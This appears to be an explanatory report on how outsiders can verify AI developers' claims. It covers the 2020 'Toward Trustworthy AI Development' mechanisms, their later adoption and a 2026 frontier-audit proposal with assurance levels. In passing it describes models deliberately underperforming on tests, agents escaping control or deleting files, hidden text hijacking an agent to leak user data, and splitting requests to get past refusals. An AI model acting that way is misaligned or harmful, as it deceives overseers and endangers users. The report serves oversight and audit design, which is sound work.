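# Proposals for verifiable and accountable AI development

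## What it means to verify a claim about AI development

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish ethical principles, safety policies and reports on how new models were tested before release. Research on verifiable AI development is about how outsiders could find out whether the statements in these documents are true. Those outsiders include customers, insurers, regulators, competitors and, in some proposals, rival governments.

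Much of the vocabulary comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that grew out of an expert workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had stated principles of some kind. The report argues that such principles are not binding, that it is often unclear what they require, and that outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer is following them. It draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions and engineering practice that surround a manufacturer rather than on its advertised concern for safety. The report calls for something comparable for AI developers.

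Much of the evidence that would settle a claim about AI development is not public, and some of it should stay confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies are right to keep some evidence private. Details of how a model might help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon would be useful to the people whom the safeguards are meant to stop. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds that companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage, and that states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. What companies do publish rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result.

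### An example claim and its parts

Suppose a developer states, "We run no model inside the company until it has passed our safety tests." This claim is about internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, often before any public release. Testing public products reveals little about it. Internal deployment is also a current concern. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported in October that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI research fellows who had written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

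The 2020 report defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose truth can be assessed with evidence and argument. The developer's statement qualifies because one log entry showing an engineer working with an untested model would refute it. The report also lists a promise to act in line with society's interests among the things developers might claim, but it is hard to think of a log entry that would refute that. Verifying most claims about a company's conduct can at best show that they are likely or unlikely to be true. Mathematical proof, which computer scientists call formal verification, applies to narrow technical properties under stated assumptions.

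Even so, the claim needs some tidying before anyone could check it. Read literally it defeats itself, since nobody can test a model without running it. "Run" has to mean something like putting the model to work on anything other than its own training and testing. "Model" is slippery too, because developers save many snapshots of a model during training and go on to adjust the finished product, and somebody has to decide which of these count as new models. With those points settled, the claim comes down to four statements of fact:

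1. The company's list of its models is complete.
2. For each model on the list, the recorded date of first use is correct.
3. The tests were the ones the company means by "our safety tests", with a pass mark that it had fixed beforehand.
4. Each model passed those tests before its date of first use.

If all four hold, the claim is true. The claim could also be true if one of them fails, since a model missing from the list might still have passed its tests, but nobody relying on the list could know that. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries routinely split claims this way. They divide a large safety claim into subclaims and, for each one, set out the evidence and the argument for why the evidence supports it.

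The four statements call for different evidence. Test results and scoring rules help show whether a model passed. Dates of first use have to come from system logs, approval emails or interviews with staff. Completeness is harder to verify because it is a claim that something does not exist. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as the core difficulty for any check that aims at high confidence. Records of how a company has used its computing power help, because training a large model takes a great deal of it and a gap in the records would need explaining. The same difficulty arises between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an inspector could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about hidden models that should undergo them.

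Real developers may seldom make claims this precise. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not produce structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and the science of measuring such risk is young. This seems right about claims of risk, but it applies less to claims of conduct, such as when a company first used a model. The 2020 report also acknowledges that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, though people usually care about the general ones. The example claim is checkable largely because it is narrow, and it leaves open whether a model that passes the tests is safe.

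### Evaluation, verification, audit and accountability

These four words mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. For example, suppose the company has three models, A, B and C. Outside specialists test A and B thoroughly and find that both pass. Meanwhile, the company's programmers have been using C, which nobody has tested, for a month.

The specialists carried out an evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Their results are sound, but the company's claim is still false. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and here it would have had to start by establishing how many models there were. Verification also succeeds when it shows that a claim is false, as it would if somebody went through the computing logs and found model C.

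An audit is broader than either. It is an independent party's check of a developer's claims and practices, and it draws on non-public information. Brundage and colleagues, who write about frontier AI (general-purpose systems at or close to the state of the art), want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. They include the evaluation because a company can make its claims trivially easy to satisfy, as when a developer claims only to have "thought about safety" before deployment. Similarly, a developer could keep the example claim true for years by setting itself very easy tests, and verification alone would not reveal this.

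Accountability means having to answer to someone who can impose consequences. Suppose the auditor finds model C and reports it to the company's board, but the board only thanks the auditor and the programmers carry on as before. The audit has detected the problem without holding anyone accountable. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns in its conclusion that people may never demand verification of claims that they could verify, and that when a claim turns out to be false, the people it harms may lack the power to make anyone put things right. In arms control, detecting violations and imposing consequences are jobs for different bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states keep their nuclear commitments and refers apparent breaches to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues keep this division and deal almost entirely with detection.

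### Trustworthy developers and trustworthy systems

The word "trustworthy" causes some confusion because two bodies of work apply it to different things. The 2020 report applies it to organisations, and calls a developer trustworthy if it routinely gives sufficient evidence for its claims. In the report's account, this evidence is only part of the matter, and the developer's values, its willingness to involve affected communities in decisions, and the recourse it offers to people it affects also count.

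The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, uses "trustworthy" to describe AI systems. A trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and non-discrimination. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which lists characteristics such as being reliable, secure, explainable and fair. The document is an excerpt from a risk-management framework that NIST is now revising.

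In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a critique of the European guidelines, AlgorithmWatch asks whether the AI, the people behind it, or both are supposed to be trustworthy. The official documents do not fully separate the two. The last item on the European list is accountability, in which the expert group includes auditability and redress, and organisations provide both. NIST also accepts that accountability and transparency concern both a system and the processes around it, and says that accountability "presupposes transparency".

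Either sense can nevertheless apply without the other. A model might be reliable, secure and fair by every available measure even though its developer deployed it two months before testing it. Another developer might report truthfully, with full documentation, that its newest model fails half of its tests. The example claim is about the developer's conduct, so evidence of the system's good qualities would not settle it.

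### What the checker can see

How much a checker can establish depends on what the developer lets the checker look at. For the model itself, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three levels, following usage in software testing:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor writes inputs, sends them to the model and studies the outputs.
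- **Gray-box access:** the auditor also sees some of the interior, for instance the probabilities from which the model picks its next word, or the activity of some of its artificial neurons.
- **White-box access:** the auditor sees all of the interior, including the weights (the learned numbers that fix the model's behaviour), and can train the model further.

An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's outputs and has to guess which inputs will expose a fault, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from any filter that screens its inputs or outputs. An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a harmful output, and can use further training to bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning does not reveal. *From Transparency to Accountability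 and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but recommends it as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited.

Sources disagree about which category of access covers training data. Brundage and colleagues include it in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically leaves it out. Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. For the example claim, outside-the-box access matters more than the other three categories. An auditor with all the weights of every model on the company's list would still not know whether the list was complete, or on what day an engineer first used one of the models.

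In April 2026, Harack wrote that developers generally gave evaluators only black-box access. By September, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. But an auditor with that access may still see nothing relevant to the claim being verified.

Research on verification also borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover must show that it keeps a rule, and the verifier checks. The prover may be a company, and the verifier may be a regulator or private auditor. Under a treaty, the prover would be a government, which would have to make its own companies comply. Baker and colleagues note that the prover may be trying to prove something false, and that a verifier can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

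The verifier, like the prover, may have secrets. Harack observes that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A prover who sees the questions beforehand can also "teach to the test" and produce a model that passes, which defeats the purpose of testing it.

### Three questions that divide the proposals

Proposals for checking such claims differ first in whether they examine a model, a company, a data centre or a state. Tests on a model can show whether it passed, but finding out when staff first used it requires examining the company. A check on a data centre is meant to determine which jobs ran on its chips without relying on the company's own list, and a check on a state has to account for possible undeclared data centres. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part of an organisation, such as a single model,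 and draw a conclusion about the whole.

The evidence needed to verify a claim depends on who must be convinced. The 2020 report includes examples of a user who wants to translate sensitive documents, a regulator tracing the cause of a crash, an academic without industry's computing power, and a developer wondering whether its competitors are cutting corners. A reputable auditor's signature may satisfy a business customer but may well not satisfy a rival government, particularly if the other side chose the auditor.

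Verification also depends on how much deliberate deception the check must withstand. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions justify, from those that rely heavily on what the company provides to those that could rule out any deception that matters. Baker and colleagues start with the hard case of states determined to conceal what they are doing. For the example claim, an ordinary review of company records would probably catch an experiment that an engineer forgot to register, but it would be of little use against a company or government that had kept an entire training run out of the records.

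## The 2020 proposal: ten mechanisms for checking developers' claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) is mostly about developers who want outsiders to believe their claims but lack the means to prove them. It has 59 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes, including OpenAI, Google and the University of Cambridge. The project started at the April 2019 workshop as a general inquiry into trust in AI development, and the lead authors narrowed it to verifiable claims during writing. They acknowledge in an appendix that fewer than a third of the workshop's participants were women and that the workshop needed more people from low-income communities.

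In *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, an announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, said that almost all AI developers wanted to act responsibly, but that it had been unclear "what they can concretely do". The ten mechanisms address that problem.

### Why checking might reduce the pressure to cut corners

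Suppose two companies each have a new model that would speed up their programmers' work, but testing it first would take six weeks. Each would wait if it knew that the other was waiting too. But neither can see what the other is doing, so each suspects that waiting will put it behind, and both skip the tests. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* calls this kind of competition a "race to the bottom", in which developers give up safety, security, privacy or fairness to gain an edge. It argues that developers would feel less pressure to cut corners if they could check each other's claims.

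This depends on what the checks reveal. A company can wait more easily if it has evidence that its competitor is testing its models. Evidence that the competitor is skipping tests would presumably make waiting harder, unless somebody can penalise the competitor. Mutual checking also doesn't address a third company that stays out of the arrangement.

The paper also gives other reasons for wanting verifiable claims. People whom AI may harm deserve a chance to scrutinise what developers tell them, and once a type of claim can be checked, customers and lawmakers can raise their standards. But being able to verify claims would not be enough to make development responsible, according to a footnote to the summary. Some important claims cannot be verified, and governments and standards organisations would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

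### Institutional mechanisms

The authors use "mechanism" for any process, system or approach that generates evidence about behaviour. They chose ten for which they had relevant expertise and could see a useful next step, and sorted them into institutions, software and hardware.

Developers have good reasons for keeping some evidence private, but these can also become an excuse for avoiding scrutiny. Third-party auditing is meant to solve this problem by having an outside auditor examine the private material under secure conditions, so that the developer need not publish it. The 2020 report describes several possible arrangements, including a body with government-backed powers to impose sanctions, a group of private expert organisations, and an internal audit after which the company publishes some of the results. At the time, there were no established techniques for auditing AI systems, and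 the authors doubted whether a single licence could cover auditors in such a varied field. They therefore recommended first setting up a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits.

Red teaming deals with risks that developers fail to foresee. A red team adopts an attacker's mindset and methods to look for weaknesses in a plan, an organisation or a technical system. This was routine in computer security, but few AI developers in 2020 had the relevant expertise. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommends that developers run these exercises and share their tools and best practices. It also suggests a professional community working across companies, so that smaller developers could use a red team they could not afford alone. However, the paper warns that if everyone in the community used the same methods, they might all miss the same faults and leave developers with a false sense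 of security.

Bounties pay outsiders to find problems, whereas red teams mostly draw on a company's own resources. Software companies had long offered "bug bounties" for security flaws, but people who found bias or safety problems in AI systems had little incentive to report them and no formal way of doing so. Journalists and academics had uncovered many of the known cases, including racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that affected millions of patients. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that developers pilot bias and safety bounties. They would have to decide how much to pay for faults of different severity, when to make a fault public, and how to handle faults that nobody knows how to fix. The paper suggested that a company might sometimes pay for these anyway, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits.

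The last institutional mechanism is sharing AI incidents, which are cases of unexpected or unwanted behaviour that cause or could cause harm. Publishing incidents embarrasses the company involved and mainly benefits others, so developers tend to publish good news. The 2020 report proposes that a neutral third party collect incidents under a non-disclosure agreement and remove identifying details. Researchers could then search the resulting database for patterns. The report recommends that developers share more incidents and publicly commit to doing so routinely. It acknowledges that further mechanisms would be needed to prove that a company had not left any out.

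### Software mechanisms

An audit trail is a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing. Aircraft flight recorders are one example. In 2020, AI developers could already log code changes, training runs and all of a model's outputs, but they had no standard for which records to keep, how to link a safety requirement to the test that checks it, or how to protect the log from tampering. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommends that standards bodies work with companies and academics to write audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and publish them free of charge.

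Interpretability research tries to explain how and why a model produces its outputs. Without such an explanation, it is hard to check a claim about how the model will behave in an unfamiliar situation. The proposal calls for explanations that give users enough insight to follow how the model reached a prediction and that are faithful to what the model actually does. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the correct explanation to compare against. A clear but wrong explanation could encourage unjustified trust. The proposal recommends that developers and funders support interpretability research with a focus on risk assessment and auditing, including work on models that are interpretable from the start.

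Privacy-preserving machine learning is a set of techniques that protect the data, the model or both while a model is trained and used. In federated learning, phones or organisations keep their raw data and send only updates to a shared model. Encrypted computation lets a model train and run on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it requires more computing and communication. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise, so that results show patterns in a group but reveal little about any individual.

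The 2020 report illustrates the use of noise with a survey. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads, say, they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the result. If a fraction *p* of people would truthfully answer yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4, because on average half of the respondents tell the truth and another quarter answer yes because of the second flip. If 40% answer yes, the estimate for *p* is 30%, but nobody can tell whether a particular person's yes was truthful or came from the coin.

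These techniques let a developer back its privacy promises with something stronger than a legal agreement. Encrypted computation might also let a developer share a sensitive model with auditors more securely. In 2020, though, mainly large technology companies had the necessary skills in both machine learning and cryptography, and there were no common standards for evaluating new techniques. The proposal recommended that developers build, share and use suites of tools, and measure the tools' performance against common standards.

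### Hardware mechanisms

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer, making them harder for an intruder elsewhere in the machine to reach. iPhones use one to protect face recognition data. These enclaves existed on ordinary processors in 2020, but large models increasingly ran on specialised chips called AI accelerators. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommends that industry and academia develop security features for accelerators, or agree on best practices for using secure hardware in machine learning. One attractive feature would be a guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip.

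High-precision compute measurement means accounting in detail for the computing power that a project uses. Research papers often gave a figure for this, but their methods of counting differed. A common measure counts arithmetic operations, but an operation on 8-bit numbers makes different demands on a chip from one on 64-bit numbers. Projects may also mix several kinds of chip, or start from a model that somebody else has trained. Better figures would help researchers compare results and help auditors spot computing power that a company had not accounted for. The proposal recommended that at least one AI lab try a detailed estimate for a single project and report on whether others could adopt the method. It did not recommend requiring comprehensive accounting from everybody, because this would be costly and might not work outside simple projects.

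The final mechanism is computing power for academics. Academics often have no financial stake in a company's claims, but many could not afford to rebuild a large model or test it thoroughly. With more computing power, they could replicate industry results, develop open alternatives to commercial systems and run automated searches for faults. The 2020 report recommends that government funding bodies substantially increase their support, perhaps by buying computing time in bulk or building facilities. Companies also donate computing time, but the report describes this as unreliable in the long term because it depends on the companies' commercial fortunes.

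### The 2021 revision

*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) is a shorter, updated version of the proposal, published in *Science* in December 2021 by twelve of the original authors. It kept the institutional and software mechanisms, left out the three hardware ones, and regrouped the remaining seven by how each produces trust. Red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy techniques help developers adopt good practices internally. Auditing, bounties and incident sharing give outsiders reasons to evaluate developers and pass on what they learn to users.

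Avin and colleagues argue that auditing can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. They want auditors to have strong incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns.

An appendix to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also gives practical advice on competition law, which can make it risky for rival companies to cooperate even on safety. It explains that US courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence of anticompetitive behaviour. In the leading case, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that price competition between engineers was unsafe, and the Court treated this as an attack on the basic policy of the competition laws. Avin and colleagues suggest that an independent third party could carry out red teaming, and that outside auditing avoids several of the legal concerns. Common standards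 are also less risky if governments mandate them or companies develop them openly.

The 2020 report's survey of software methods covers reproducibility, in which an outside team recreates an AI system and examines it to check the developer's claims. Doing this for the largest models would take a great deal of computing power.

### What became of the ten recommendations

Of the ten mechanisms, auditing has advanced furthest in law. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a statute that requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors. The act takes effect in January 2027 and its annual audit requirement in January 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the act as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits.

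Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December, Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

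All this goes well beyond a task force, but methods have developed more slowly. Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 report, has since co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of the most capable AI systems. Its staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 a great start but only an early "bronze standard". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, made a related objection to the Illinois bill, complaining that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims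 to mitigate risks*, 2026).

Bounties have caught on in a narrower form than was proposed in 2020. Avin and colleagues mention an early pilot in July 2021, in which Twitter rewarded researchers for finding biases in its image-cropping algorithm. OpenAI has run a bounty for ordinary security flaws since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month OpenAI (2026) added a public bounty for safety flaws. It covers, for instance, hidden text that hijacks an AI agent into leaking a user's information, if the attack works at least half of the time. The listed categories don't include bias, although the company may reward other flaws case by case. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.

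In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a separate bounty for jailbreaks involving dangerous biology into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The company selects the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements, so the programme is much like red teaming by invited outsiders. It may well improve the safeguards, but it gives the public less evidence of how well they work, because the people who know the test results have agreed to keep them confidential.

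The non-profit Partnership on AI set up a public database of AI incidents, which Avin and colleagues describe as drawing on both public sources and developers' reports. Dougherty explains that the Illinois law will require developers to report incidents that could cause harm. They will have 72 hours to do so, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers will no longer have the option of keeping these incidents quiet, but other developers will not necessarily learn the lessons that the authors wanted shared.

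The table lists these results alongside the status of the other mechanisms in 2020 or 2021. Developers may have made much progress on those mechanisms since then.

| Mechanism | Outcome or last known position | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | Adopted in part, 2026 | One state law, with audits from 2028; voluntary pledges by six companies |
| Red teaming | In use at large labs, 2021 | Avin and colleagues found little exchange of experience between organisations |
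| Bias and safety bounties | Adopted in a weaker form, 2026 | OpenAI pays for some safety flaws; bias is not a listed category |
| Incident sharing | Adopted in part, 2026 | A public database, and an Illinois law that will require reports |
| Audit trails | Early progress, 2021 | Guidelines for documenting models, but no logging standards for the full range of uses |
| Interpretability | Active research, 2021 | Avin and colleagues still wanted common standards and tests of compliance |
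| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Growing use, 2021 | More open-source tools, but no standard software libraries and limited awareness among developers |
| Secure hardware | Early demonstrations, 2020 | Worked on general-purpose processors, not on chips designed for machine learning |
| High-precision compute measurement | No common method, 2020 | Several approaches in use, some of which had spread between organisations |
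| Computing power for academics | Uneven support, 2020 | Generous sponsors for some laboratories, but a clear overall gap with industry |

### How the toolbox handles the example claim

Audit trails would supply most of the evidence for the claim "We run no model inside the company until it has passed our safety tests". A good log would record when the company set its pass mark, when each model passed, and when staff first used it. The only thing missing would be proof that the log lists every model. But *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommends audit trails only for safety-critical applications, and a company might argue that its programmers' use of a model to write code is not safety-critical.

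Compute measurement can help an auditor check whether the company's list of models is complete. Suppose the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in three months, and its records account for 92. The other 8 units might be idle time, or they might have gone into training an unlisted model. The measurements need to be precise, because if they could be wrong by 10 units either way, the auditor cannot be sure that there is a gap. The recommended pilot would not be enough, since it covers one project and the auditor would need figures for the whole company. Even those figures would probably not expose a model that the company had obtained ready-made or had produced by lightly adjusting an old one.

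An independent auditor has to compare these records with what the company says. A red team could help by trying to deploy an unregistered model and seeing whether the company's controls stop it. Incident sharing might expose a breach later, if an untested model caused problems and the company reported them.

The other mechanisms contribute less. Bounty hunters cannot test a model they cannot use, and academics cannot replicate one they have never heard of, even with plenty of computing power. Interpretability research is about how a model works, so it cannot show when staff started using it. Secure hardware and privacy techniques could help confirm what a computer ran without exposing confidential data, but only if the auditor already knew about the computer.

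An employee who had used the untested model might provide better evidence than any of these mechanisms. The 2020 report does not list whistleblowing among its ten mechanisms, but it describes policies that give staff safe channels for raising concerns as "key foundations" for verifying claims. It adds that employees need to know what their organisation is working on, and that managers have to take their concerns seriously.

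### What the proposal left open

The authors write that they are "uncertain which claims are most important to verify". Developers can therefore offer evidence for some claims and avoid making others. The Illinois law has a similar problem, because its auditors check whether a company complies with its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. Wisor would like outsiders to evaluate the risks directly and judge when a model is ready for release.

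*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also leaves open who should pay for audits, mentioning the audited companies, large players in the industry and taxpayers as possibilities. It discusses one possible system, a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private organisations compete to design and carry out the detailed oversight. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress is partly similar. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large developers would retain them to perform audits. An auditor hired by the company it audits has a conflict of interest. The 2020 paper expresses the hope that reputation would help, as it does in financial accounting, where firms prefer credible auditors.

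Finally, developers don't have to use any of these mechanisms. This matters less if Belfield was right that almost all developers want to act responsibly. But the argument about cutting corners suggests that competition can override good intentions, and a company under that pressure may be the least willing to open its records. The authors conclude that regulation will be necessary to make developers provide evidence for their important claims. Once its act is in force, Illinois will be able to fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Dougherty reports that the law covers models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of such a model's annual revenue.

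Some developers have nevertheless supported mandatory audits. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, and OpenAI has since endorsed another proposal to require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that expects to pay for audits anyway has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay too.

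## Independent audits of whole AI companies

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) made ten recommendations, and the one on auditing called only for a task force to study how to do it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a much fuller plan. They propose that independent auditors examine the leading AI developers as whole companies, with access to confidential records, staff and models. Every audit report would state how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

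The plan appeared alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded after seven years at OpenAI. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). It researches standards, builds tools for auditors and plans some pilot audits with companies, but does not intend to become an audit firm. Brundage writes that no single donor provides most of its money, though several AI developers have offered it free use of their models.

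### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage and colleagues also favour companies publishing more, but they argue that this cannot produce well-founded trust on its own. Companies rightly keep some details confidential, and much of the evidence needs an expert to interpret it.

They also expect public evidence to become less informative. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for their own staff or selected customers, and tests of public products would reveal nothing about those systems. Future systems may combine several models to solve problems that people struggle to follow, and the final answer will then reveal little about how the system reached it. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

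In other industries, outsiders see private material and publish conclusions about it. Accountants examine the books of listed companies, for example, and laboratories test electrical goods. Brundage and colleagues find both encouragement and warnings in such industries. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing staff who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management.

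Under the proposal, most auditors would be private firms and non-profits, partly to avoid concentrating oversight of AI in one institution. Governments also find it hard to hire and keep the necessary experts, but they would still set minimum requirements for auditors and penalise negligent ones.

Brundage argues that AI companies should be audited even if AI is not exceptionally dangerous. Electricity and the internet were very important but otherwise normal technologies, and whole industries grew up to deal with their risks. If AI is more dangerous than they were, the case for outside checks is even stronger.

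### What an audit would cover

Audits would cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes using a system for cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. Unintended system behaviour is behaviour that causes harm nobody asked for, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files or a system escaping human control. Information security covers the theft of users' data or a model's weights, and sabotage of the model. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence.

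Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did no great harm. This is a useful check against harms that people have already reported, but the database would not include a catastrophe that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, because they wanted to include only risks that they could link directly to what a company did or failed to do.

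To assess these risks, the lead auditor examines the company through three "lenses". The first covers models and systems, including unreleased versions, customer-specific versions, and the filters and login controls around them. The second covers how much computing hardware the company has, how secure that hardware is, and what jobs it runs. The third covers governance, including who decides whether to release a model, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners.

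Auditors can use one kind of evidence to interpret another. If a company cannot account for all its computing power, it may be hiding a training run, or it may not know what its own teams are doing, and either would matter to an auditor. Similarly, an employee's test report that says a model is safe deserves less weight if interviews show that managers were pressing the employee to finish before a launch date.

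### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about one part of a company and still draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this abstraction error can happen.

Portfolio blindness means examining a company's most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. A company might have a carefully controlled public chatbot and an internal research model that can change the company's own code. An auditor who tests only the chatbot may correctly find it safe but miss the larger risk from the internal model.

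Configuration drift occurs when a system changes after the audit, or when the audited settings were never the ones in use. For example, an auditor might test an assistant that can only answer questions, and a week later the company might let it browse the web and send emails. The model's weights are the same, but the assistant can now do more damage. Relaxing a filter for some users, or sending their questions to a different model at busy times, can have a similar effect.

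Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse a direct request for a harmful program, but an attacker can divide the job into harmless-looking pieces, request them from several accounts and combine the results. Academic researchers demonstrated this kind of attack before investigators found it in real use. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

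The last error is a mismatch of security boundaries. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring while keeping the model's weights on a poorly defended research server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

These examples give good reasons to look at the whole company, but they don't show how to combine findings about weights, chips and management into one judgement. Brundage and colleagues say this needs research and suggest adapting the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for individual systems, but a company-wide version would have to cover all of the developer's systems, including those that change weekly.

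### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. The two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, while the two higher levels are for cases where the company might be lying.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
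|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a system, plus its written reasoning and output probabilities; filters on or off; organisation chart; written statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some red teaming; document review; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
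| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; safety cases; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red teaming; looking for deliberate underperformance; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, given work on protecting secrets and standardising methods |
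| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; computing records with cryptographic evidence of their origin; any process, decision or relevant employee | Automated monitoring of models and computing; review of major decisions as they happen; study of models' internal workings | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
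| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs throughout the company and physical sites at short notice | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; taking sample chips apart to look for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

The practical differences are easier to see with the claim "We run no model inside the company until it has passed our safety tests."

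At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. The audit can expose dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not abilities that take great skill to bring out or systems that the company doesn't mention. For the example claim, an auditor could report that one model did well in the auditor's own tests, and that the company's paperwork shows the model was tested for safety before it was first used. But both dates would come from the company, and the auditor could say almost nothing about the company's other models.

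An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly. Suppose the company lists 20 models. The auditor chooses five, repeats some of their safety tests, and compares the results and dates with logs, approval records and interviews. The auditor might report that all five passed before the company deployed them. That would be good evidence about those five and, if the sample was representative, reasonable evidence about the other 15. But the sample could not include a model that the company left off the list. An AAL-2 audit can catch sloppiness and selective reporting of test results, but the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them.

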